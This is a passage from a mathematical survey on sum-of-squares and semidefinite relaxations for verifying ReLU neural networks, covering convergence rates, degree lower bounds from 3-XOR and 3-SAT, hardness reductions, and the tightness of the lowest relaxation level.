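Each rate in the table comes with an example that converges no faster. For the hypercube, one such example is the earlier polynomial (1 − x²)(1 − y²). Baldi and Slot's proof that it has no Putinar certificate looks at the corner (1, 1). Suppose that

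(1 − x²)(1 − y²) = σ₀ + (1 − x²)σ₁ + (1 − y²)σ₂.

The left side is zero along the two edges that meet at the corner, which forces all three multipliers to vanish there. Since the multipliers are nonnegative everywhere, they grow at most quadratically with distance near the corner. At the point (1 + t, 1 − t), which lies outside the square for small positive t, the left side is about −4t². On the right, only the σ₁ term can be negative, and its size is at most of order t³, so the two sides cannot be equal.

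Adding a small ε to the left side makes an identity possible, but σ₁ must then rise steeply near the corner, which only a high-degree polynomial can do. Baldi and Slot deduced that the error is at least of order 1/k⁸. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues raised this lower bound to order 1/k⁴, which matches the upper bound.

This example depends on the type of certificate. A Schmüdgen certificate may also multiply the constraints with each other, and then (1 − x²)(1 − y²) is a product of two constraints and needs no further proof. The drawback is that m constraints have 2ᵐ products, each with its own SOS multiplier. On the hypercube these extra terms don't improve the worst-case rate. The Choi–Lam polynomial

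x₁⁴ + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₄² + x₄²x₂² − 4x₁x₂x₃x₄

is nonnegative, since the average of its first four terms is at least |x₁x₂x₃x₄|. Its error is of order 1/k⁴ even with Schmüdgen certificates. The three-variable Motzkin polynomial converges somewhat faster, at exactly the rate 1/k⁶.

For general Archimedean constraints, the example of slow convergence has three variables. The task is to prove x₃ ≥ 0 on the part of the unit ball where x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁x₂x₃ + x₃⁵ ≥ 0. The claim is true because the last polynomial factors as x₃(x₁x₂ + x₃⁴), which is negative whenever x₃ is. But LICQ fails at the origin, where the gradient of this polynomial is zero.

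### Whether networks meet the conditions

The ReLU encoding violates LICQ at every feasible point. For a neuron with input z and output a, write g₁ = a, g₂ = a − z and h = a(a − z). The constraints are g₁ ≥ 0, g₂ ≥ 0 and h = 0. Because h = g₁g₂, the product rule gives

∇h = g₂∇g₁ + g₁∇g₂.

If z < 0, the neuron outputs zero, so g₁ = 0 is active and ∇h = g₂∇g₁ is a multiple of ∇g₁. If z > 0, then g₂ = 0 is active and ∇h = g₁∇g₂ is a multiple of ∇g₂. If z = 0, both g₁ and g₂ are zero, so ∇h = 0. The active gradients are dependent in every case, so the 1/k⁴ guarantee does not apply to any network with a neuron encoded this way.

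Rewriting the ReLU constraints in the same variables can't make LICQ hold everywhere. Under LICQ, a feasible set that is a curve in the plane must be smooth except at its endpoints, but the graph of a ReLU has a kink at z = 0.

The Łojasiewicz exponent Ł is at least 2 if some neuron can switch sign on the allowed inputs. At z = 0 and a = t, the inequalities hold and the equation is off by t², but the nearest point of the graph is t/√2 away. If the input constraints describe a box or ball, Ł is exactly 2 at any depth, because when every constraint is off by at most δ, each neuron's output is off by at most about √δ, and later layers multiply these errors by at most a constant.

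The table below compares what successive theorems guarantee for a ReLU network when Ł = 2. Between its first and last results, Baldi and Mourrain, with Adam Parusiński, removed n from the exponent. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga, 2026) then improved the exponent further.

| Result | Error bound for Ł = 2 | Factor in level for a tenfold smaller bound |
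|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Mourrain | k^(−1/(5n)) | 10^(5n) |
| Baldi, Mourrain and Parusiński | k^(−1/17) | 10¹⁷ |
| Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues | k^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues | (log k)⁴/k² | about 3.2, ignoring the logarithm |

The improvement is very large, but the logarithm in the last row is not negligible. At level 1,000, shrinking the bound tenfold requires multiplying the level by 4.75. The expression (log k)⁴/k² increases with the level k up to k = 7, and it doesn't fall below its value at k = 2 until k = 80.

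Polynomial activations do better because their constraints satisfy LICQ. If a neuron computes a = z², the gradient of a − z² has the entry 1 for a, and the equations of earlier layers do not contain a. The gradients of all the equations are therefore linearly independent, even when those of the input box constraints are included. Adding a ball constraint too large to be active ensures the Archimedean condition, and the 1/k⁴ rate then holds. The sector constraint for tanh, a(z − a) ≥ 0, fails LICQ at z = a = 0 because its gradient is zero there.

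Failing LICQ is not evidence of slow convergence. Writing the same constraint twice breaks the condition wherever that constraint is active, but it changes none of the bounds. The example of two ReLUs on a disc also fails LICQ, and level one was exact. How fast the hierarchy converges on typical ReLU networks remains open. The theorems only exclude rates slower than (log k)⁴/k².

### Constants and starting levels

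Someone choosing between level one and level two needs the values of C and k₀, which the theorems do not give. For the hypercube, Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist and depend only on n and the degree d of the polynomial. In the other cases, the constants depend on the specific polynomial and constraints.

Some earlier results are explicit. Laurent and Slot's 2021 theorem concerns Schmüdgen certificates on the hypercube. It bounds the error at degree (r + 1)n by C(n, d)/r² times the difference between the largest and smallest values of f, provided that

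r ≥ πd√(2n).

For fixed d, the constant C(n, d) is polynomial in n. The degree has a factor of n because the proof multiplies n one-variable kernels, one for each coordinate. For a quadratic polynomial in two variables, the condition requires r ≥ 13, which means degree 28, or level 14. In 1,000 variables, it requires r ≥ 281, which means level 141,000.

Baldi and Slot's bound for Putinar certificates starts at an even higher level. Suppose a quadratic polynomial in 1,000 variables is positive on the hypercube and its largest value there is ten times its smallest. Even if an unspecified constant in their theorem takes the smallest value they allow, the theorem guarantees a certificate only from about level 690,000. The general bound of Baldi and Mourrain has a constant that includes the factor Dⁿ, where D is the highest degree among the constraints and n is the number of variables. With quadratic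 constraints and 1,000 variables, this factor alone is about 10³⁰¹.

The number of constraints can also matter. Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues move the problem to a hypercube with an extra variable for each of the m constraints, so their constant depends on n + m. A ReLU network has at least three constraints per neuron. Sparse hierarchies use one matrix block for each group of variables that share constraints. Korda, Magron and Rios-Zertuche proved in *Convergence rates for sums-of-squares hierarchies with correlative sparsity* (2023) that the exponent for these hierarchies depends on the size of the largest group.

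None of the explicit hypercube bounds applies at level one or two, even for a polynomial in two variables, so they give no prediction at the levels people can run on networks. Low levels may still work well there, since the bounds are worst-case upper limits and the proofs are far from tight in n.

### What a smaller error costs

On the hypercube, reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of ten requires multiplying the level k by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, once k is large. With ten variables, going from level 10 to level 18 increases the main Gram matrix from 184,756 rows to 13.1 million. The memory for one copy rises from about 0.14 terabytes to about 690.

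When k is much larger than n, the number of rows N grows in proportion to kⁿ, so an error of 1/k⁴ is of order N^(−4/n). Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the number of rows by 10^(n/4), which is about 316 for ten variables and 10²⁵ for a hundred. Under the general Archimedean rate, the factor is 10^(n/2), ignoring the logarithm. So although the error falls quickly with the level, it falls very slowly with the size of the SDP unless there are only a few variables.

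With 1,000 variables, levels 10 and 18 are both too large to solve. Even moving from level one to level two multiplies the number of matrix rows by 501, and no convergence theorem guarantees that this step will shrink the gap by any particular amount.

### When some level is exact

The gap often closes at a finite level. Nie proved that this happens for almost all choices of the coefficients, under conditions on the minimising points. Schlosser (2025), in *Convergence rate for linear minimizer-estimators in the moment-sum-of-squares hierarchy*, describes the usual test, flatness. After solving a level, one compares the rank of the optimal moment matrix with the rank of its submatrix for monomials of lower degree. If the ranks agree and the difference in degree is large enough for the constraints, the bound is the true minimum, and one can extract minimising points from the matrix.

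Flatness is a useful stopping rule but helps little with planning. Schlosser points out that deciding in advance whether a given problem will become exact, or at which level, is computationally hard. Nie's theorem gives no bound on the level. A statement about almost all coefficients also does not cover ReLU networks, because the equation for each neuron is the product of its two inequalities, and almost any small change to the coefficients would break that relation.

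*Exponential convergence of sum-of-squares hierarchies for trigonometric polynomials* (Bach and Rudi, 2022) proves that the error shrinks exponentially with the level if f curves upwards in every direction at its global minimum. This is much faster convergence, but it does not guarantee exactness. The result carries over to ordinary polynomials on a box with Schmüdgen certificates. It does not cover constraints that link the variables, so it applies only if f is a polynomial in the network's inputs alone.

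For binary variables there is a known level at which the bound becomes exact. If n variables each take the value −1 or 1, Laurent and Slot's 2024 survey reports that the hierarchy needs a number of levels proportional to n in the worst case. Level n is always enough, provided that f has degree at most 2n, and the certificate is easy to write down. For each point v of the binary cube, let

δᵥ(x) = ∏ (1 + vᵢxᵢ)/2,

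where the product runs over all n variables. This polynomial has degree n, equals 1 at v and equals 0 at every other binary point. Any f that is nonnegative on the cube therefore agrees there with the sum of f(v)δᵥ(x)² over all 2ⁿ points v, and this is a sum of squares.

That certificate is a list of the values of f at every point. Its Gram matrix has 2ⁿ rows, one for each product of distinct variables, since xᵢ² = 1 removes higher powers. With 30 variables, the matrix has about a billion rows, and evaluating f at each point would be less work than solving the SDP. The binary networks of Yang and colleagues had 1,000 hidden neurons, so a level proportional to n is impractical for them. Finite convergence would help large networks only if the exact level stayed low as n grew, and for some families of problems it provably does not.

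## Problems on which low-degree certificates provably fail

Convergence theorems describe what happens as the level grows for a fixed problem. Certifying networks of increasing size involves a family of problems in n variables, so we also need to know how the required level depends on n. For several natural families, unconditional proofs show that the level must grow in proportion to n.

### Pseudo-moments

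Three numbers that are each −1 or 1 cannot add up to zero, because a sum of three odd numbers is odd. Level one of the sum-of-squares hierarchy cannot prove this.

The reason lies in the dual picture. If a list of values for the monomials of degree up to 2k passes every level-k test, its entries are pseudo-moments, whether or not any real distribution has them as averages. Let Ẽ[p] be the value that the list gives to a polynomial p, term by term. When the constraints are equations hᵢ = 0, the tests are Ẽ[1] = 1, Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every q of degree at most k, and Ẽ[hᵢq] = 0 whenever hᵢq has degree at most 2k. A certificate that the equations have no solution is an identity

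−1 = σ + Σ hᵢqᵢ

in which σ is SOS. Applying Ẽ to both sides gives −1 on the left and a nonnegative number on the right, which is impossible. So if pseudo-moments exist at level k, no such certificate exists at level k.

For the three signs, take Ẽ[xᵢ] = 0, Ẽ[xᵢ²] = 1 and Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] = −1/2 for i ≠ j. The moment matrix has eigenvalues 0, 1, 3/2 and 3/2, so every square passes. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, we get Ẽ[s] = 0 and Ẽ[sx₁] = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the equation s = 0 passes too. Level two succeeds because

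s(s − 2x₁x₂x₃) = 3

whenever each xᵢ² = 1, and s = 0 would turn this into 0 = 3. For any odd number n of signs, work by Dima Grigoriev and Monique Laurent in the early 2000s shows that the level must be at least (n + 1)/2.

### Random equations on three signs

In a 3-XOR problem, the goal is to find n signs that satisfy m equations of the form xᵢxⱼxₖ = b, where each b is −1 or 1. Writing the signs as bits turns these into linear equations modulo two. Suppose we choose the triples and right-hand sides at random, with m = Δn, where Δ is the constraint density. At Δ = 10, with high probability, no assignment satisfies more than about 69% of the equations. Gaussian elimination quickly proves that the equations can't all hold, by combining them until it reaches 1 = −1.

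Grigoriev proved in 2001 that the SOS hierarchy needs a level proportional to n for systems whose equations overlap little. Grant Schoenebeck rediscovered the proof in 2008 and applied it to random systems. Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017) credit both for the result in *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*.

The pseudo-moments come from a limited form of elimination. Squared variables equal 1, so multiplying x₁x₂x₃ = b by x₃x₄x₅ = c gives x₁x₂x₄x₅ = bc. We derive every equation we can in this way, discarding any with more than 2k variables. Let x_S be the product of the variables in a set S. If we derive x_S = b, we set Ẽ[x_S] = b, and we set Ẽ to 0 on every other product.

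This definition works only if the derivation never reaches 1 = −1. In a random system, with high probability, every group of at most αn equations has many variables that occur in only one equation of the group, where α is a small constant depending on Δ. These variables cannot cancel, and a contradiction has no variables left, so it must combine more than αn of the original equations. Each multiplication at most adds the sizes of two groups, so some earlier step must have combined between αn/2 and αn equations. The result of that step has at least cn variables, for another constant c. If 2k < cn, the rule discards it, and the contradiction never appears.

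The assigned values must also make the square of every polynomial of degree at most k nonnegative, which means the moment matrix must be positive semidefinite. Two products x_S and x_T of degree at most k are related if the derivation fixes the value of x_Sx_T. If x_S is related to x_T and x_T to x_U, then x_S is related to x_U, because x_Sx_U again has at most 2k variables. The products therefore fall into separate groups. The moment matrix is zero between groups, and within each group it is a vector of signs times its own transpose, so it is positive semidefinite.

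So every level below cn/2 gives a bound of 100% satisfied equations, although at most 69% can be satisfied at Δ = 10. At a level proportional to n, the Gram matrix has exponentially many rows. This limit applies to SOS certificates and the programs that search for them, but not to algorithms in general, since elimination can determine in polynomial time whether all the equations can be satisfied.

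The same pseudo-moments show that SOS fails on random 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each true if at least one of its three literals is true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Each clause follows from the XOR equation stating that an odd number of its literals are true, so pseudo-moments that satisfy the equations also satisfy the clauses.

### Density, cliques and volume

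More constraints make a contradiction easier to find. Kothari and colleagues measured by how much, for every type of constraint. Suppose a constraint's satisfying assignments support a probability distribution under which any t of its variables look like independent coin flips. Then SOS certificates of degree

Θ(n / (Δ^(2/(t−1)) log Δ))

cannot refute a random system. For 3-XOR and 3-SAT, t = 2 and the degree is of order n/(Δ² log Δ). With a million variables, and with the unstated constant set to one, this is about 4,300 at Δ = 10 and 22 at Δ = 100. At Δ = 1,000 it is less than one, so the obstacle is gone. That last case has a billion constraints, in line with the general rule that polynomial-time SOS needs about n^(3/2) of them. Known algorithms match the trade-off up to lower-order factors.

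Kothari and colleagues combined their bound with work of Lee, Raghavendra and Steurer to show that every polynomial-size SDP relaxation, not just sum-of-squares, needs roughly as many constraints to refute such systems.

A second family of problems involves cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other. If each pair of n vertices is joined with probability one half, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices, which is fewer than 40 in a graph with a million. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) proved that at any fixed degree the SOS bound on the clique size stays at n^(1/2 − o(1)). Level one already gives a bound of order √n, about 1,000 here, so further levels gain little until the degree grows with n. For the proof, Barak and colleagues chose pseudo-moments that imitate graphs with a large planted clique, so that low-degree tests give the same average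 results for both.

Grigoriy Blekherman's volume result concerns typical polynomials instead of a particular family. For polynomials in n variables, the normalised size ratio between nonnegative and SOS polynomials grows faster at higher degrees, like √n at degree four and like n at degree six. This ratio is an average per dimension, so the SOS polynomials' share of the volume is the inverse of the ratio raised to the dimension of the space. Degree-four forms in 100 variables have 4,421,275 coefficients, so even a ratio of 2 would leave the SOS polynomials a share of about 2^(−4.4 million). At any fixed even degree from four upwards, this share tends to zero as n grows.

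### Writing a formula as a ReLU network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network violate a property. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. A version with one hidden layer also transfers the SOS bounds from 3-SAT to network verification.

Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, and let the network have inputs x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1. The literals are xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. For a clause with literals ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, one neuron computes

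u = ReLU(1 − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − ℓ₃).

At binary inputs, u is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Fractional inputs would spoil the test, because setting every input to 1/2 makes all these neurons zero. So the network also computes v = x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output is

F(x) = Σ uⱼ + Σ dᵢvᵢ,

where dᵢ is the number of clauses that contain variable i. Rounding every input to the nearer binary value removes the second sum. It raises each clause neuron by at most the three distances of its own variables, so F does not increase. The minimum of F is therefore the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates, and the property F ≥ 1/2 holds exactly when the formula has no solution. The network has m + 2n hidden neurons, counting one per input that passes x through unchanged.

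Pseudo-moments for the formula can be converted into pseudo-moments for the network by replacing each neuron's variable with a polynomial of degree at most three in the inputs. At binary inputs, a clause neuron equals (1 − ℓ₁)(1 − ℓ₂)(1 − ℓ₃), and ReLU(2x − 1) equals x. After the replacement, each constraint on a neuron involves at most three inputs and holds at all their binary values. By the list-of-values construction for binary variables, the constrained expression therefore equals the square of a polynomial of degree at most three, given x² = x. So pseudo-moments of degree 6k for the formula pass every level-k test for the network.

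These pseudo-moments make every clause neuron and every distance zero, so the SOS bound on F is 0 at every level up to a constant times n. With high probability, every assignment violates at least 2% of the clauses in a random formula with Δ = 10, so with a million inputs the true minimum of F is at least 200,000. Adding redundant constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each neuron, changes only the constant multiplying n, as long as each constraint links a bounded number of neurons.

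The 3-XOR bound carries over in the same way, since four clauses express one equation. Once someone has read the equations off the weights, Gaussian elimination can settle properties of the resulting networks that low SOS levels cannot.

The other two results apply less directly to networks. A reduction from cliques to networks usually requires exactly one vertex from each of several groups, a condition that Barak and colleagues' pseudo-moments are not guaranteed to satisfy. Blekherman's theorem compares volumes in the space of all polynomials, and the polynomials that arise from networks make up a very small part of that space.

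### Networks with few inputs

The formula network has as many inputs as the formula has variables. Verification becomes easy when the number of inputs is small and fixed. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of its input space, so one can list the regions and solve a linear program on each. A single layer of 1,000 neurons divides a three-dimensional input space into at most 167 million regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 2.7 × 10²³. For ℓ layers of width n and d inputs, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a running time of n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the input length N.

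They then asked whether d has to be in the exponent. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d if some algorithm solves it in time F(d) · N^c, where c does not depend on d. Finding a clique of k vertices, with k as the parameter, is the standard example of a problem thought not to be FPT, and a W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as that. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is W[1]-hard in d, even for networks with one hidden layer and no constant terms.

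The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each vertex has an integer label. In a small example with two colours, the labels are 1 and 2 for one colour and 4 and 8 for the other, so each of the four possible sums (5, 6, 9 and 10) identifies one pair. For every colour, a function made of ReLUs has narrow spikes of height 1 at that colour's labels. For every pair of colours, another function has spikes where the two inputs add up to the sum of the labels at the ends of an edge. The sum of all these functions reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph has the required clique, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that. The network has three ReLUs for each vertex and each edge.

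Further reductions show that it is W[1]-hard to approximate the maximum of such a network within any factor, or to compute its Lipschitz constant. Froese and colleagues also proved that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm verifies these networks in time ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) for any function ρ, so listing the regions is close to optimal.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

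Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Two AI systems refuted it in October 2026. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

times a polynomial, for clauses of any fixed length. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found independently, together with a proof in Lean. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary proof in 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

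The new algorithms don't make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In theory, however, the new algorithms make 3-SAT another problem on which SOS is not the best method. Because of the degree bound, SOS takes time exponential in n to refute a random formula, and the new algorithms take less.

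The sharper statement about networks no longer has a proof, but nobody has shown it to be false. The proof reduced 3-SAT to a clique problem and the clique problem to one about networks. Using a fast 3-SAT algorithm to refute the statement would require reductions in the opposite direction, and translating another problem into 3-SAT often takes too many variables. The new algorithms save a factor of about √(log n)/log log n in the exponent, so an encoding with n log n variables cancels the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies this obstacle for problems whose solution must be connected.

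Other hypotheses could replace ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can decide in time 2^(o(k log k)) whether a graph whose vertices form a k by k grid has a clique with one vertex in each row. Like ETH, this would rule out finding cliques in F(k) · n^(o(k)) time, and Froese and colleagues' reduction would extend that lower bound to networks. A new clique algorithm in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reduces the exponent only by a constant factor, so it does not contradict the lower bound. But the same paper lists two other long-standing hypotheses, 3SUM and APSP, that were refuted in 2026, which is a reason not to rely heavily on a new one.

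An older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, can be used to bound the dependence on the number of neurons. It rules out only algorithms that save a fixed power in the exponent, which the new algorithms do not do. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to transfer the hypothesis through reductions. Since the formula network has m + 2n hidden neurons, the paper's theorem implies that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm verifies all networks with M hidden neurons in time 2^(O(M^(1−ε))), times a polynomial in the input length, for any ε > 0.

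| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SOS needs a level proportional to n on 3-XOR, 3-SAT and their networks | None | Stands |
| Verification is NP-hard | None; P ≠ NP to exclude polynomial time | Stands |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d | None; FPT ≠ W[1] to exclude F(d) · N^c | Stands |
| No algorithm takes ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time | ETH | Open; follows from the k×k Clique Hypothesis |
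| No algorithm takes 2^(o(M)) time for M neurons | ETH | Open; the Satisfiability Hypothesis gives a slightly weaker bound |

The W[1]-hardness result is weaker than the statement it has to replace. It suggests that the exponent of N must grow with d, but it would allow an exponent of √d, which for 100 inputs is 10 instead of 100. The underlying assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], has also lost some support because the argument that derived it from ETH is no longer available. Molter still treats it as a usable assumption and derives many lower bounds from it.

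*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes from the refutations that unconditional lower bounds matter more, but notes that they are far out of reach for general computation. The SOS degree bounds are unconditional because they concern only SOS proofs, which are the relevant kind for someone who has already chosen to certify a network with SOS.

### Whether trained networks are hard instances

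All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size, or networks built from random formulas. Froese and colleagues point out that extra structure can make the problems tractable. For example, if a network's output is a convex function of its input, one version of its Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time to compute.

The formula network is hard on the full box, where each input may move by 1/2 from the centre, but it becomes easy when the perturbation radius is small. At the centre every clause neuron receives 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and moving each input by at most r raises this by at most 3r, so all the clause neurons stay at zero if r is below 1/6. The rest of F is a sum of one-variable functions, and even the triangle relaxation finds its exact minimum. The hardness therefore requires many neurons that can switch sign in conflicting combinations. Robustness properties with a small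 radius are much less like these instances because they leave many neurons on one side of zero.

Large weights do not explain the difference between the two cases. The clique network needs narrow spikes, which training that penalises steep slopes would discourage, but the hidden layer of the formula network uses only weights of size 1 and 2. A large margin does not guarantee an easy proof either. In the random case, the true minimum is a fixed fraction of the number of clauses, yet the SOS bound is still zero.

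The hard instances also deserve attention because they are typical, since random formulas are hard with high probability. Low-degree certificates fail on them because they contain many small constraints that conflict only when taken together. A wide layer whose neurons share inputs could produce something similar without any design. Gaussian elimination solves 3-XOR despite this difficulty, but it would probably not help here, because it relies on exact equations and trained weights have no such exact structure. Even in 3-XOR, if someone flips a small share of the right-hand sides in a solvable system, elimination detects a contradiction but cannot determine how many equations can still be satisfied together.

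The property being certified can also make the problem hard. Suppose a network has learned to check whether an assignment satisfies a given formula. Proving that it never outputs yes is then equivalent to proving that the formula has no solution. Properties that cover very large input sets are more likely to be hard in this way than properties of a small neighbourhood.

No theorem shows whether trained networks are among the problems on which low-degree certificates must fail. Small-radius robustness problems seem to resemble the hard families only weakly. The asymptotic bounds also rule out little at moderate size. With 1,000 variables, Δ = 10 and the unstated constant set to one, the 3-SAT formula gives degree 4, and carrying the bound over to a network loses a factor of six, so it no longer excludes any level. If level one fails on a trained network of that size, the cause must lie in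 the relaxation of that network's own layers.

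## How tight the lowest level is on ReLU networks

Level one is usually the only level that a computer can solve for a whole network, so its relaxation gap determines which properties people can prove in practice. Any positive semidefinite matrix P whose top-left entry is 1 is a weighted average of matrices vvᵀ, where each vector v starts with a 1 and assigns a value to every input and neuron. If every assignment satisfied the network's constraints, the average objective could not fall below the true minimum, and the bound would be exact. The gap arises because level one imposes the constraints only on the averages, so individual assignments can violate them.

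Level one can be loose even for a single neuron a = ReLU(x). If the input lies between 0 and 1, a always equals x, so the maximum of a − x is 0, but level one gives an upper bound of 1/8. This value is reached by a mixture with weight 3/4 on the point x = a = 1/2 and weight 1/4 on the point x = −1/2, a = 0. The second point lies outside the allowed inputs, but x and x² both average 1/4 over the mixture, so the constraint x(1 − x) ≥ 0 holds on average and the mixture is a valid level-one solution. The average of a is 3/8, so a − x averages 1/8.

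### Three nested cones

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* gives conditions that ensure every run is genuine. It splits each neuron's input into a positive part a and a negative part b with ab = 0, and turns each inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable.

The program then imposes the square of each linear equation as well. For an equation ℓ(v) = c, it requires ℓ(v) to average c and ℓ(v)² to average c². This gives ℓ(v) zero variance, so every run satisfies the equation.

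The program also requires P to be completely positive, meaning that it is an average of matrices vvᵀ whose vectors v have no negative entries. Every product ab is then nonnegative, so their average is zero only if each product is zero, and every run obeys the ReLUs. The slack variables are also nonnegative in every run, so the inequalities hold. The optimum of this convex program is therefore the true minimum, but optimising over completely positive matrices is NP-hard.

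Two larger cones are easier to handle:

| Cone | Condition on P | What each run must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Completely positive | An average of vvᵀ with v ≥ 0 | Every constraint |
| Doubly nonnegative | Positive semidefinite, with no negative entry | The linear equations |
| Positive semidefinite | No negative eigenvalue | The linear equations |

A doubly nonnegative matrix can hold the second moments of a random vector that sometimes has negative entries, as long as the product of any two entries has a nonnegative average. In a certificate, this condition adds the constraint that the product of any two nonnegative variables is nonnegative. The doubly nonnegative and completely positive cones coincide for matrices with at most four rows, so they differ only when several variables interact.

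An experiment on 100 random networks measured how much each condition matters. The networks had two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output, so an exact solver could find the true minimum. The doubly nonnegative program was often exact. Dropping the condition that P has no negative entry gave relative errors from 243 to 51,000, which makes the bounds useless. Dropping the squares of the network equations gave errors from 63 to 40,000. The linear input constraints mattered least, and the bound was sometimes exact without them.

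These programs set no upper or lower limits on the neurons. Other published SDPs omit some of the conditions above but add such limits, and their errors were much smaller than those of the reduced programs. Their median gaps were still orders of magnitude larger than the doubly nonnegative program's, and the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact. However, ten neurons are very few, and the doubly nonnegative program needs an inequality for every entry of P, which makes it harder to solve on larger networks.

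### When the bound is exact

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies the problem of finding the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the output of the last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. The usual robustness problem, finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification, is the limit of this problem as ρ grows and the target moves away with it.

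For one hidden layer, Zhang proved that level one is exact if ρ is small compared with the smallest entry of ẑ and the layer's original values are close enough to ẑ. Both thresholds depend on the weight matrix W, and WWᵀ must be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs. Under these conditions, no neuron can output zero and stay within ρ of its target, so all the neurons are active at every allowed point and the true problem is already convex. The theorem therefore covers easier cases than most robustness problems.

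In experiments, level one was exact more widely than that, but only for one layer. Zhang solved 1,000 instances on a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, and the success rate was 100% for the first layer alone and 0% for the first two or more layers.

A network with one neuron per layer explains the effect of depth. Since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), adding layers does not change the function. Let x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.4. The output must reach 0.6, so the smallest change to the input is 1.6 at any depth. Without limits on the neurons, Zhang's geometric formulation gives these bounds:

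| Hidden layers | True smallest change | Level-one bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

The bound is exact if all the optimal vectors are parallel to e, where, as before, each variable is a vector and its value is its projection on e. In the three-layer solution, the input still has the value −1, but its vector has moved by 1.05 at right angles to e. The first neuron's value is 0, as it should be for a negative input, but its vector has length 1.05. The second neuron's vector is tilted towards e and has the value 0.51, and the third neuron's value is 0.63. Each layer can turn some of the extra length into a larger output, so a deeper network needs a smaller change to the input.

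In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (July 2026), Azuma, Kim and Yamashita study the level-two relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. They first remove every neuron whose input cannot change sign. The remaining, undecided neurons are the vertices of an input-sharing graph, in which an edge joins two neurons that depend on a common input. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved exactness when each neuron has its own separate input. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita prove that the level-two relaxation is also exact when the graph is a matching, in which each neuron has at most one neighbour.

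Two neurons that share inputs must also depend on those inputs through the same weighted sum, up to a factor, and the objective must be expressible through that sum too. Each neuron must have private inputs that can make it positive or negative, whatever values the shared inputs take. With inputs between −1 and 1, the neurons 2u₁ + u₂ and 2u₃ − u₂ qualify, but 0.5u₁ + u₂ and 0.5u₃ − u₂ do not, because when u₂ = 1 the first is always positive and the second always negative.

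Under these conditions, a separate level-two certificate for each neuron or pair is enough, because the bounds add up to the true optimum. The proof shows that the convex hull of a pair is exactly two single-neuron hulls linked by the shared sum, and then combines their certificates.

Few trained networks meet the theorem's conditions. In a fully connected layer, every neuron normally uses every input, so when two or more are undecided, none of them has private inputs. The theorem therefore applies only if at most one neuron is undecided. Where it does apply, linear programming can also find the answer, without an SDP. Each part of the graph has at most two undecided neurons, so it has at most four sign combinations, and each gives a linear program.

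### Adding cuts

Some gaps can easily be closed by adding cuts, which are inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies. In this section's first example, the triangle relaxation's upper bound is a ≤ x, and adding it closes the gap completely. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, by Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, adds the triangle upper bound for every neuron. Neither level one nor the triangle relaxation is always tighter, but the combined SDP is at least as tight as both.

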